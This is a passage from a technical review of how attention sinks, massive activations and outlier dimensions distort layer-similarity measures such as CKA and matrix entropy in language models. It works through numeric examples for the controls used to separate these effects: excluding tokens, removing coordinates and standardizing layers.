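The last term covers the case where the remaining share is spread evenly over the other r − 1 directions, which maximizes the entropy.

If c = 100 and α = 0.1, the top component holds at least 100.1/101, or 0.991, of the squared norm. With rank 128, the three terms are about 0.009, 0.042 and 0.043, so the entropy is at most about 0.09 nats. The maximum for that rank is log 128, or 4.85 nats.

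The ratio c compares one token with all the others combined, so it depends on the length of the text. If the first token's norm is 100 times that of each other token, c is 10,000/127, or about 79, in a text of 128 tokens. In a text of 4,096 tokens with the same norms, c is 2.4 and the guaranteed share falls to 0.71. The depth of an entropy valley is therefore comparable between studies only if their texts are similar in length.

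Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the bound nearly matches the measured entropy in the middle layers of Pythia 410M, where the first token dominates. They conclude that massive activations are the main influence on the geometry there. This is well supported for the matrix as a whole, but it also means that the entropy barely depends on the other tokens. In the example above, the entropy is 0.094 nats if the remaining 0.9% of the squared norm is spread evenly over 127 directions, and 0.051 nats if it all lies in one direction. These two cases look the same on a plot that runs from 0 to 4.85. Once the large row is removed, their entropies are about 4.7 and 0.3 nats.

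In a text of 128 tokens, centring the columns removes less than 1% of the large row's squared norm, so CKA remains sensitive to that row.

### Deleting the row and changing the model

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the causal claim by preventing the large row from forming. In LLaMA3 8B, they removed the first layer's feed-forward contribution to the first token. Entropy stayed between about 0.4 and 0.5, whereas it normally falls to 0.02. The sink rate, normally between 0.85 and 1.0, fell to zero, and the first token's norm stayed within a factor of two of the other tokens' norms. In the two models where massive activations grow in several stages, blocking all the stages eliminated the compression, while blocking one only reduced it. The researchers also mention models in which sinks persisted after the compression had gone.

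The units of the entropy figures are unclear. The text gives them in bits, but the plots show "normalized entropy", and the paper doesn't define the normalization. In bits, 0.5 would correspond to 2^0.5, or about 1.4, equally strong directions, so the model would still be extremely compressed after the intervention, which contradicts the paper's interpretation of the result. If the figures are fractions of the maximum entropy at rank 128, 0.4 to 0.5 corresponds to about 7 to 11 directions, and 0.02 corresponds to about 1.1. This reading makes more sense and also fits the worked example, where the bound of 0.094 nats is 1.9% of the maximum.

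A second experiment, on Pythia 410M, capped the largest value in the first token's state at various levels. According to the text, lowering the cap raised entropy and weakened the sinks, though its effect on the sinks was less predictable. A figure caption contradicts this by associating smaller activations with more compression, but the theorem is consistent with the text.

Both experiments intervene during the forward pass, so they can change the other tokens too. Every later token can attend to the first one, so if the first token's state changes at layer 1, the other tokens' attention weights change at layer 2, and so do their states from then on. Deleting the first token's row from the stored states doesn't affect the other rows, because the forward pass has already finished.

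For this reason, the LLaMA3 result cannot show whether ordinary tokens are compressed in the middle layers. The entropy of the full matrix would have risen even if no ordinary token had changed, simply because the huge row was gone. The other tokens may also have changed because they no longer had a sink to attend to. Comparing three quantities at each layer would separate these effects:

- the entropy of the intact model's full matrix
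- the entropy of the same matrix without the first row
- the entropy of the altered model's matrix, also without the first row

The first two differ because of the row itself, and the last two differ because the other tokens change.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues don't report the second quantity. They show that a massive activation can produce the valley and that preventing the activation removes it, but not whether a smaller valley remains among the ordinary tokens. The theorem doesn't resolve this either, because it doesn't bound the entropy of the rows other than x₀.

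### The precedent in image networks

Nguyen and colleagues had already used deletion on its own with image networks. When they left out the images with the largest projections on the first principal component, the block of similar layers disappeared. As in sink exclusion, they did not change the networks.

The projections fell into two groups. Most images had small projections, while the dominant images had projections orders of magnitude above the median. The dominant images also had far larger activation norms, and their activations pointed in similar directions. In networks without a block, the projections formed a single group, and the highest-ranked images differed from layer to layer.

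Part of the result follows from how Nguyen and colleagues chose the images, because removing the examples with the largest projections on a component will reduce that component's variance in almost any data. But they also had evidence that didn't depend on this ranking. They made solid-colour images from the top-left pixel of the originals, and those with the right colour activated the layers inside the block even more strongly than the dominant images had. Blue worked for one training run and white for another, although the two networks had the same architecture. So a block could reflect a real feature of the data and still differ between two networks that learned the same task.

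Dominant images are only partly analogous to massive activations in language models. The dominant images varied between training runs and made up as much as 10% of the data, whereas massive activations occur on a few tokens in largely predictable positions. Nguyen and colleagues could also train networks that lacked the block without losing accuracy, but a trained language model can depend heavily on its massive activations.

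### Choosing which tokens to exclude

The simplest rule is to drop the first token. This requires no measurement, applies equally to every layer, and cannot depend on the result. It is enough for LLaMA2-13B, MPT and GPT-2, where Sun and colleagues found massive activations only on the starting token. In LLaMA2-7B, it misses the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2, it also misses other delimiters and words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of". Since the rows for these tokens have extreme values in the same few coordinates, any that remain can preserve the dominant direction.

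A norm threshold finds attention-sink tokens wherever they occur. It usually excludes any token whose norm exceeds some multiple of the layer's median. If the threshold is applied separately at each layer, the set of excluded tokens can change with depth and create an artificial boundary between layers. Suppose 127 ordinary tokens have norm 1 and point in unrelated directions, and the threshold is 20. At one layer the sink has norm 21, so the rule removes it and the entropy is log 127, or 4.84 nats. At the next layer its norm is 19, so it stays in and the entropy is 1.83 nats. The plot shows a drop of three nats even though the model's representations have barely changed.

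Absolute thresholds are hard to apply across models because typical sizes vary. The largest values are about 400 in LLaMA-3.2-1B and above 15,000 in LLaMA2-70B. In Gemma 7B the first token is large from the start, so an absolute threshold would miss the depth at which it becomes much larger than the other tokens, while a relative threshold would detect it.

The third option is to exclude tokens that receive a lot of attention. This targets sinks directly, but it is biased toward tokens near the beginning of the text. Under causal attention, a token at position k, counting from zero, receives no attention from the k tokens before it, so its score cannot exceed (T − k)/T. A full stop in the last 30% of a text can never reach the 0.3 threshold, even if every later token attends only to it. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues partly address this with a score that measures how concentrated a head's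 attention is on any token. The score revealed a head in Pythia 410M whose sink was not the first token.

Within a layer, attention runs before the feed-forward part, so a massive activation written by the feed-forward part of layer 7 can first affect attention at layer 8. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports strong sinks from the layer after the onset. A rule based on each layer's own attention could therefore fail to exclude the row with the massive activation at the onset layer, causing a dip in entropy there. Sinks in the middle layers also vary in strength with the prompt, so the same rule may exclude different tokens from different texts.

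Researchers can keep the same set of tokens at every layer by flagging each token whose norm exceeds a relative threshold at any layer, then deleting all flagged tokens from every layer. This removes some ordinary rows from the early layers, but it keeps the comparison between layers fair, and CKA needs the same tokens in both layers anyway. In models such as Mixtral-8x7B, the flagged tokens could include many function words, and removing them would change the linguistic make-up of the sample.

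Even a fixed set of excluded tokens can be selected on the quantity being measured. Entropy depends on squared norms, so removing the largest rows tends to raise it even in data that contain no sinks. One safeguard is to apply the threshold to one collection of texts, list the positions and token types it flags, and exclude those from new texts, so that the exclusions don't depend on the norms of the rows under study. This list will miss tokens whose norms become large only in certain contexts, such as the digit "2" in dates, which Sun and colleagues observed in LLaMA2-70B. Reporting results under two exclusion rules shows how much they depend on the choice of rule.

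### When exclusion could hide a real boundary

The main objection to this control is that the sink may serve a function, so that the layer where it forms marks a real change in processing. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues argue for this view in their Mix-Compress-Refine proposal. In the early layers, attention is diffuse and tokens exchange information widely. When the massive activation appears, many heads begin to attend to the first token, which adds almost nothing to their output, so mixing slows down. In the last layers, token norms become similar again, and heads attend to the current token or the one before it. Their evidence for these phases comes from attention patterns and from lens and probe results at different depths.

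Only some of this evidence is independent of the large row. The average entropy of the attention weights drops from above 0.7 to between 0.3 and 0.4 after the first few layers. This drop describes where ordinary tokens attend, so it remains after the first row is deleted from the state matrix. The fall in matrix-based entropy, however, follows from the massive activation by the theorem. The proposal uses that activation to define the phases, so the fall can't separately confirm the border of the first phase. Lens-based performance starts to improve about halfway through the middle phase, but Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues don't count this as a separate phase because no massive activation begins or ends there.

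Trained models do seem to depend on these values. Sun and colleagues set four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, and average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average values instead made almost no difference, so the model depends on those averages but not on the small variations around them. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* masked coordinates of the first token's state before it entered attention in Qwen3-4B. Masking 10% of the coordinates slightly raised average accuracy, from 64.4% to 64.9%, while masking all of them reduced it to 37.9%. Fine-tuning with the full mask in place brought it back to 62.2%, which suggests that further training can remove much of the dependence.

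*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports similar evidence from models trained from scratch. Models with a different normalisation had no huge activations and predicted text as well as the baseline, but they still formed sinks. In other runs, gates that depended on the current state suppressed both the huge activations and the sinks, with little increase in perplexity. A large row is therefore one way for a model to regulate attention, and the depth at which it appears may depend as much on the architecture as on how the layers divide the work.

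Deleting the first token, the attention sink, from the comparison removes only that token's own transformation. The remaining rows come from the intact model, in which every token could still attend to the sink. If the sink changes how the model processes ordinary words, those words' states still reflect the change.

The more serious risk is that a geometry measure misses a real change. If attention starts contributing less to each token, the states may drift more slowly from that layer on without any jump in their entropy or CKA, so the curve could still look smooth after exclusion. To check for this, a researcher can measure how much attention adds to ordinary tokens at each layer, relative to the size of their states. If that amount drops where the sink forms while the geometry of the remaining tokens changes smoothly, the boundary reflects a change in how tokens exchange information rather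 than in how their states are arranged.

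## Removing outlier dimensions and dominant directions

Excluding sink tokens does not remove a coordinate that is extreme for nearly every token. Researchers handle such coordinates by deleting columns of the state matrix or projecting out the leading principal components of the states. Either operation can change the results of every tool in the earlier table, so checking whether a boundary remains afterward is a real test, though how demanding it is depends on which coordinates the researcher removed. The removal also discards information about the text if those coordinates carried any.

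### One coordinate's share of a cosine

A cosine is a sum over coordinates, so it splits into one term for each. Timkey and van Schijndel define the contribution of coordinate i to the cosine of two states u and v as

CCᵢ(u, v) = uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A coordinate's share of the anisotropy is its average contribution to the cosine similarity between random pairs of tokens, divided by the mean cosine. One study computed these shares from 500,000 pairs of Wikipedia tokens in four models from 2018 and 2019, each with 768 coordinates. If the shares were equal, each coordinate would account for about 0.13%. In XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for 99.0% at layer 10 and 99.6% at layer 11. In Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give a word the same vector in every context, no coordinate accounted for more than 10.5%.

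Deleting a coordinate that contributes 99.6% of the cosine leaves more than 0.4% of it, because the deletion also shortens the vectors. XLNet's mean cosine at layer 11 was 0.981, of which the large coordinate contributed 0.977 and the others 0.004. If all states have similar lengths, the others hold at most 0.023 of the squared length, so the mean cosine after deletion is at least about 0.004/0.023, or 0.17. This agrees with Timkey and van Schijndel's measurements. After they removed the top five coordinates at each layer, the mean cosine was at most 0.25 in every layer of every model, and it varied much less with depth. Most of the difference in anisotropy between layers had therefore come from these few coordinates.

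For two tokens drawn independently, the average of uᵢvᵢ is the square of the coordinate's mean. The share is therefore large mainly for coordinates whose mean is far from zero, such as the one in XLNet's last layer that averaged 180 while the others averaged −0.08. Ranking coordinates by this share will miss those with a large variance but a mean near zero.

### Comparing cosines before and after removal

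In a second test, Timkey and van Schijndel checked whether removing coordinates changes which pairs of tokens are similar. They computed the cosine of every pair, removed the k coordinates with the largest contributions, computed the cosines again and correlated the two sets. The squared correlation, r², is the share of variance in the original cosines that the new ones explain.

| Model and layer | Mean cosine | Share of the top coordinate | r² after removing one | r² after removing three |
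|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.124 | 0.150 |

In BERT's layer 11, one coordinate almost entirely determined which tokens had high cosine similarity. In GPT-2's layer 11, three coordinates contributed almost equally. Removing the first (k = 1) left r² high because the other two still affected the cosines. A high r² after removing one coordinate is therefore weak evidence that similarity depends on many coordinates.

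Timkey and van Schijndel also report results for k = 5, which equal those for k = 3 to three decimal places in every transformer layer. Removing two more coordinates would almost certainly change some of the values, so one column probably repeats the other by mistake. If so, the last column above could show the results of removing either three or five coordinates.

A middling r² is also harder to interpret than it looks. Consider the earlier example in which every state has the value 60 in one coordinate and 767 random values elsewhere. Because that coordinate is constant, one might expect r² to stay at 1. The cosine of two states is

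(3,600 + d) / √((3,600 + A)(3,600 + B))

where d is the dot product of their other values, and A and B are the squared lengths of those values. To a first approximation, d causes 60% of the variance in this cosine, while A and B cause 40%. After removal the cosine depends almost entirely on d, so r² is about 0.6. A perfectly constant coordinate could therefore produce a result like RoBERTa's 0.566, whereas BERT's 0.046 is much harder to explain that way.

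The effect of removing a coordinate also depends on the similarity measure. In BERT's last layer, the r² between cosine similarities before and after removing one coordinate was 0.213. For Euclidean distance, which is unaffected by shared means, Timkey and van Schijndel instead removed the coordinate with the highest variance, and r² was 0.990.

### Recent comparisons of layers

*Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* applies the same idea to similarity between layers. It computes the cosine between one token's states at two depths and averages it over 128 web texts of 2,048 tokens each. The early layers of LLaDA-8B looked almost identical over spans of more than 15 layers. Setting channel 3848 to zero before computing the cosines removed much of this similarity, although LLaDA's layers remained more alike than those of Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama, zeroing the largest channel barely changed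 the result. The paper presents these results as heat maps, which show the contrast between the models clearly but not the exact size of the drop.

The result for LLaDA is convincing because its channel is up to five times as large as the next one and stays high at every position. The paper compares the channel to a constant bias. If that comparison is accurate, subtracting the mean would have nearly the same effect as deleting the channel, and the channel would barely affect linear CKA even if it were left in.

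The result for Llama is less informative. Llama's five largest channels are similar in size, so removing one resembles the GPT-2 test at k = 1. The measure also gives each of the 2,048 positions equal weight, so extreme values on one or two tokens hardly affect it.

*LastOPD* tested the effect of removal on CKA between a 28-layer student model (Qwen3-1.7B-Base) and a 36-layer teacher (Qwen3-4B). On the raw states, scores in the middle of the map averaged 0.98 and varied little between layer pairs. Student layers 1 to 15 all had teacher layer 6 as their best match. After the researchers deleted the top 1% of channels (20 of 2,048 in the student and 25 of 2,560 in the teacher), the best matches moved closer to the diagonal, where layers at the same relative depth are paired. But none of teacher layers 16 to 26 was the best match for any student layer, and the two models' last layers scored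 only 0.38.

Deletion thus showed that the uniform block depended on about 1% of the channels, and it revealed an ordering by depth that the block had hidden. Extreme channels do not always hide such an ordering. JustRL-1.5B and R1-Distill-1.5B, two closely related models in the same study, have channels more than 30 times the median size, yet their raw CKA map has a clear diagonal that averages 0.983. The two models share 93% of their largest channels, so those channels may also account for part of that agreement.

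### Clipping values and projecting off components

*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* clips outlier dimensions instead of removing them. It limits values in the five highest-variance coordinates to within three standard deviations of each coordinate's mean. These five hold about 19% of the variance on average. Clipping works only on rare extremes, although the paper describes it as a way to suppress any outlier dimension. If a coordinate is +60 on half the tokens and −60 on the rest, its standard deviation is 60 and clipping changes nothing. If another coordinate is 6,000 on one token in 10,000 and ordinary elsewhere, its standard deviation is also about 60, but clipping reduces its variance from about 3,600 to about 4. Clipping is therefore closer to a control for massive activations than to removing a coordinate.

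The standard way to remove dominant directions comes from Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, who developed it for static word vectors. It has three steps:

1. Subtract the mean vector μ from every state.
2. Find the principal components u₁, u₂ and so on.
3. Subtract each state's projection onto the first D components.

Mu and Viswanath suggested setting D to about a hundredth of the number of coordinates, or 7 for a width of 768. They expected the procedure to spread the variance more evenly over directions. According to *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018), they also argued that the leading components mostly encode word frequency, which has little to do with meaning.

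The third step needs care with transformer states. *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) writes it as subtracting the projection of the original state from the centred one. The component along uᵢ then becomes

uᵢ·(x − μ) − uᵢ·x = −uᵢ·μ

which is a constant instead of zero. The difference is negligible when the mean is small. If XLNet's coordinate with a mean of 180 were a leading component, however, every processed state would have the value −180 there, and all the cosines would stay close to 1. Projecting the centred state avoids the problem.

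When one column has high variance and is uncorrelated with the others, it is itself the first principal component, so deleting it and projecting off that component remove the same thing. In other cases they can differ completely. Take states with four coordinates:

- Coordinate 1 is always 10.
- Coordinate 2 is s + a.
- Coordinate 3 is s + b.
- Coordinate 4 is c.

The variables s, a, b and c are independent and have mean zero. The variance of s is 50, and the other three each have variance 1. The first principal component is the sum of coordinates 2 and 3, divided by √2, and its variance is 101.

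| What the researcher removes | Constant 10 | Shared signal s | Difference a − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate 1, with the largest mean square | gone | remains | remains |
| Coordinate 2, tied for the largest variance | remains | remains in coordinate 3 | gone |
| Coordinates 2 and 3 | remains | gone | gone |
| The mean and the first principal component | gone | gone | remains |

Deleting coordinate 2 doesn't remove the dominant signal because coordinate 3 holds a copy. Deleting both coordinates removes the signal but also discards their difference, which might encode something the researcher wants to study. Projecting out the leading component keeps the difference, but it alters every coordinate that contributes to the component, so it is harder to say what was removed. The leading component may also come from a single sink token, in which case projection removes that token's direction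 from every other state.

### What the removed coordinates encode

Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity also affect a model's predictions. They set one coordinate to zero at one of the last four layers and measured the change in predicted probabilities, averaged over 10,000 predictions. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing a dominant coordinate had almost no effect. The gap between a coordinate's influence on cosine similarity and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT. Across the models, zeroing a dominant coordinate often changed the predictions more than zeroing an ordinary one.

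In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found a far stronger dependence on outlier dimensions when they disabled the same dimensions in the output of every layer at once. Disabling two outlier dimensions raised RoBERTa's prediction loss from 1.99 to 7.85, while disabling two random ones left it at 2.00. In a fine-tuned BERT, disabling dimensions 308 and 381 lowered its score by 44 points on a sentence-similarity task and 28 on an inference task.

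These findings are compatible, since removing a coordinate at one late layer may have little effect even if removing it at every layer has a large one. The two studies also chose their coordinates differently, one by contribution to cosine similarity and the other by unusually large normalisation weights. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled BERT's two dimensions before fine-tuning, no task lost more than 2.9 points, so fine-tuning could largely compensate for their absence.

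Timkey and van Schijndel found that the highest-variance coordinates respond strongly to the first position and to full stops. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, correlated the size of BERT's two outlier dimensions with how often each token occurs in training text. The correlation was highest in layers 4 to 6 for dimension 381 and in the first layers for dimension 308. Deleting both therefore removes more frequency information from some layers than from others, which could move a boundary that depends on word frequency. Puccetti and colleagues also found that disabling both dimensions in the model removed the columns of strong attention to special tokens and punctuation.

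They count a dimension as an outlier only if removing it damages accuracy at least five times as much as removing others. The damage they report is therefore partly a result of this selection criterion, but the correlation with frequency is not.

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, studied the last layer of eight models with up to 14 billion parameters. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its typical size was among the most extreme 1% of all values in the layer, which gave 4 to 38 outliers per model. Setting these to zero lowered next-word accuracy by 4.7 to 19.2 percentage points in six models and by less than half a point in OPT-13B and Gemma-9B. Removing the same number of random coordinates changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points.

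In most of the models, the outliers made frequent words more likely to be predicted. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the 36 outliers of Pythia-12B, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of 50,000 texts and used just 195 different tokens, compared with 7,504 normally. For the words they made more likely, these 36 coordinates added about as much to the logits as the other 5,084 together. Removing them before a logit lens therefore removes the model's bias toward common words along with any artifact, and losing that bias may be enough to change the top prediction.

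Removing outlier dimensions has had opposite effects on how often different models predict common words. Pythia-12B predicted them less often, while Puccetti and colleagues found that BERT predicted them more often. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the type of model (BERT fills in masked words, while Pythia predicts the next word) or from how each study defined outliers.

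Outlier dimensions can also contain much of the information needed for a task. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) fine-tuned eight models on five two-way classification tasks, then classified sentences by thresholding only the coordinate with the highest variance. Average accuracy was 79.7% in GPT-2, compared with 81.9% for the full model, and 69.4% in BERT, compared with 83.6%. On one task, though, BERT's fifth-largest outlier did almost as well as the full hidden state. These results don't show that the coordinates held the same information before fine-tuning, but deleting outliers from a fine-tuned GPT-2 may remove much of what a probe for the task would use.

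More recently, *LastOPD* suggests that coordinates which inflate a similarity score can still be useful. When the student learned from both the teacher's internal states and its predictions, leaving the largest channels out of the comparison of states lowered the student's score on a mathematics test from 55.6 to 45.3. Leaving them out made almost no difference in the final method, which compares only the last layer and only for the first ten training steps.

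### How many coordinates to remove, and from which layers

There is no agreed value for k. The LLaDA comparison removed one channel, Timkey and van Schijndel removed up to five, and *LastOPD* removed 1% of all channels. A single value can mislead, since results for GPT-2's layer 11 were opposite at k = 1 and k = 3. Plotting the result against k is more informative because it shows whether the result settles after the first few removals or keeps changing as ordinary coordinates are removed too.

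Removing the coordinates that contribute most to the mean cosine will usually lower it, even in data without outliers, so a lower mean cosine is little evidence of an artifact. The r² test is less circular because it measures whether the same pairs stay similar. In Word2Vec, r² was 0.988 after five coordinates were removed, so removing the top contributors does not by itself force r² down. However, Timkey and van Schijndel ranked the coordinates and computed r² on the same tokens. As with sink tokens, it would be safer to select the coordinates on one set of texts and test on another, and to compare the results with removing random coordinates.

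A greater danger for anyone studying layer boundaries is to remove different coordinates from adjacent layers. Suppose layers 5 and 6 contain nearly identical states with 768 coordinates. Coordinates A and B are independent of each other and have variances of 1,010 and 1,000 at layer 5, and of 1,000 and 1,010 at layer 6. The other 766 have variance 1 and do not change. The raw CKA between the layers is above 0.999. If the researcher removes the coordinate with the highest variance at each layer, layer 5 loses A and layer 6 loses B. One large coordinate remains in each layer, and the two are unrelated, so

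CKA ≈ 766 / (1,000² + 766) ≈ 0.001

A 1% change in two variances now looks like a complete break between the layers. The entropy curve would not reveal this, because each layer still has one dominant coordinate. Removing the same coordinates from both layers, either A alone or A and B together, would keep CKA above 0.999.

Real models are close enough to this example for it to be a concern. In Llama-3.1-8B, a different channel becomes the largest at almost every layer. Macocco and colleagues found that most outliers in the last layer are not outliers in earlier ones. If a separate set of outliers were removed at each layer, the set would therefore change most sharply just before the output, where researchers often report a final stage of processing.

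A fixed set avoids this problem. Kovaleva and colleagues chose dimensions whose normalisation weights were extreme in at least half of the layers, and *LastOPD* ranked channels by their average absolute value over all layers and tokens. However, a fixed set can miss a coordinate that is extreme in only a few layers. If the missed coordinates are extreme only in the last layer, that layer will stand out and the control will seem to confirm a late boundary. Averaging raw absolute values also biases the ranking, because layers with larger states have more influence on it.

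Fixed sets work best when the extreme values stay in the same coordinates, as massive activations largely do. For other outliers, a researcher can collect the top coordinates from every layer and remove the combined set from each one. Taking five from each of 12 layers would remove at most 60 of 768 coordinates, or about 8%. This removes some ordinary coordinates from each layer, but every layer keeps the same coordinates. If a boundary appears only when each layer has its own set, the change in which coordinates are removed probably created it. If it appears only with a fixed set, a researcher can next check whether a coordinate outside the set becomes extreme at that depth.

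## Standardizing each layer

Standardization rescales every coordinate so that an outlier dimension counts about as much as any other. Unlike deleting coordinates, it keeps the information they encode. The researcher doesn't have to choose how many coordinates to remove, but does have to decide which tokens and which layers to use when computing the means and standard deviations.

### Three operations called normalisation

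Standardization, or z-scoring, subtracts the mean from each column of the state matrix and divides the result by the column's standard deviation. Scaling to unit length works on the rows instead, dividing each token's state by its length. According to the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, subtracting the mean preserves the distances between states but not the angles, scaling rows to unit length preserves the angles but not the distances, and rescaling columns preserves neither.

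| Operation | Shared mean vector | Outlier dimension with large variance | Massive activation on one token | Dominant direction spread over many coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting each coordinate's mean | removes it | leaves it | barely changes it | leaves it |
| Dividing by each standard deviation | rescales it | removes it | limits it | leaves it |
| Scaling each state to unit length | leaves it | leaves it | limits it | leaves it |

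The last column follows from the earlier example, in which each token had a value of +60 or −60 along a direction spread evenly over 768 coordinates. Every coordinate then has a standard deviation of about 2.4. Dividing them all by 2.4 leaves their proportions unchanged, so the direction still holds 82% of the variance, and equalizing the variance across directions requires whitening.

Scaling rows to unit length cannot change a cosine, which already divides by both lengths. It can change CKA and matrix-based entropy, because longer rows count for more in both. The scaling is partly justified by the architecture. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that each layer normalises its input token by token, which discards the token's norm. A difference in length alone therefore doesn't change the update the next layer computes, but the same update changes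 the direction of a long state less than that of a short one.

*Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026), a method for detecting false statements by language models, applies LayerNorm to each state to reduce differences in scale across depth, then takes the cosine distance between adjacent layers. Cosine distance already ignores scale, but LayerNorm can still change the result because it also subtracts each state's mean over coordinates and applies learned weights and offsets.

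### Centring by token position

A single mean per coordinate ignores the fact that the first token is unlike the others. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) splits the state at position t of text c, within one layer, into four parts:

h(c, t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c, t)

Here μ is the average state over all texts and positions, pos(t) is the average state at position t minus μ, and ctx(c) is the average state for text c minus μ. Centring by position subtracts μ + pos(t), the average over texts at that position. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) uses a similar split to separate positional from semantic information.

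Subtracting the mean at each position is best justified for the first token, because its state at every layer is a fixed function of its embedding. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) builds on this observation. If every text opens with the same marker, the first token's state equals the mean at that position, so subtracting the mean leaves zero. This removes the first token's massive activation without a norm threshold. Unlike subtracting one overall mean, subtracting a separate mean at each position can also change linear CKA.

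Centring by position works less well when the first token varies. The largest value in Llama 2 7B, for example, varies across texts by about 5.5% of its average. Subtracting the mean removes 99.7% of its squared size, but the remainder is still hundreds of times the median magnitude. Centring by position also misses the first full stop, whose position differs between texts, and removes any real information about position.

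Subtracting the mean across texts at each position also requires many texts. With only two, the two states at every position become exact opposites, with a cosine of −1. With C texts whose states are unrelated, the subtraction gives states at the same position an average correlation of about −1/(C − 1).

### The 2021 comparison of five versions

Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether such corrections make cosine similarity more informative by comparing it with human judgments. They used the same four models (GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet) and four datasets in which people had rated how similar or related two words are: RG65, WS353, SimLex999 and SimVerb3500. Together, the datasets supplied 4,577 word pairs made from 1,894 words.

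Because the ratings concern words without context, the researchers averaged each word's states over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences, which gave one vector per word at every layer. They then computed the similarity of each pair and its Spearman correlation with the human ratings, and averaged the correlations over the four datasets. They did this for five versions of the vectors:

- The raw vectors scored poorly in the late layers.
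- Subtracting the mean helped substantially in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates have such high variance that they still determined the cosines.
- Standardization did best overall. It improved on the raw vectors everywhere except in BERT's early layers.
- All-but-the-top, with seven components removed, generally helped, but the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 still correlated poorly with the ratings. Removing only one component worked better in RoBERTa. No number of components significantly helped in GPT-2's final layer.
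- Replacing each vector's values by their ranks improved every layer of every model, though often by less than standardization or all-but-the-top.

After correction, the late layers matched human judgments about as well as the middle layers, and sometimes better. A few coordinates had produced most of the late layers' decline, at least for word similarity. Earlier studies had taken that decline as a sign that the late layers specialise in the training task.

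The rise in correlation with human ratings is better evidence than a fall in the mean cosine, which centring causes almost by construction. Standardization does not use the ratings, so it could not have raised the correlations automatically. The averaging limits the conclusion, however, because a mean over hundreds of sentences keeps what a word's uses have in common and suppresses what is specific to each sentence. The final layers could still differ greatly in how they represent context.

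### Evidence from recent decoder models

The experiment is now a historical result about small, early transformers, but the problem it addressed has persisted. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that a handful of coordinates are 10 to 100 times the median in every transformer it examines. More recent studies tend to adopt one correction rather than compare all five. In *Everyone Was Right*, for instance, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) cited the 2021 findings as their reason for dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before measuring how six Pythia and OPT-BabyLM models represent words such as "walk" as nouns and verbs.

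The broadest recent test concerns unit-length scaling. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, summarised the CKA scores between all the layers of a model in one number:

D = L / (1 + 2 Σₖ (1 − k/L) ρ(k))

L is the number of layers, and ρ(k) is the average CKA between layers k apart. D is 1 if all layers are identical up to rotation and overall scale, and L if they are unrelated. If each layer added an equal-sized update unrelated to the others, D would be 2L/(L + 1). The gap is the percentage by which the measured D falls below this reference value, so a positive gap means the layers are more alike than unrelated updates would make them.

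Each row of the matrices was the average state of one of 10,000 web passages. One control scaled every token's state to unit length before averaging.

| Model | Largest norm of the first token, relative to other tokens | Gap without scaling | Gap with unit-length tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 310 | 23.9% | 41.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 203 | 21.1% | 42.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 25 | 26.0% | 41.8% |
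| Gemma-3-12b | 11 | −17.0% | 34.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.4 | 40.9% | 44.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.5 | 41.2% | 41.1% |

In this case the control made layers look more alike. It also shrank the differences between model families, which Gahtan and colleagues treat as characteristic of each family's training and design. Across the sixteen models in the main comparison, gaps ranged from −17% to 44% before scaling and from 30% to 45% after, so much of the apparent difference between families came from unequal token lengths. Gemma-3-27B, which they tested separately, is an exception because its gap rose only from −8.3% to 7.4%. D averages over the whole stack, so it cannot show whether any particular boundary moved.

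### How one sink token distorts the statistics

Standardization is vulnerable to the extreme values it is meant to correct, because they enter the mean and standard deviation. Take one coordinate over 512 tokens. A sink token has the value 1,000, and the other 511 values are standard normal. The mean is 1,000/512, or about 1.95, and the standard deviation is

√((511 + 1,000,000)/512 − 1.95²) ≈ 44.2

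After z-scoring, the ordinary tokens have a spread of about 0.02, and the sink has a z-score of about 22.6. Increasing the sink's value would hardly change that score, because no z-score among n values can exceed √(n − 1), which is 22.6 for 512 tokens. The sink still accounts for 99.8% of the column's sum of squares.

Standardizing a coordinate that contains a massive activation effectively deletes it for the ordinary tokens. If the massive activation first appears at layer 5, the coordinate nearly vanishes from those tokens' standardized states at that layer, even if the tokens themselves have not changed there. The effect on the whole matrix is small when two of 4,096 coordinates are affected, but it grows if the sink token has extreme values in many coordinates. A value of 20 is enough to inflate a column's standard deviation by a third.

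The order of the steps therefore matters:

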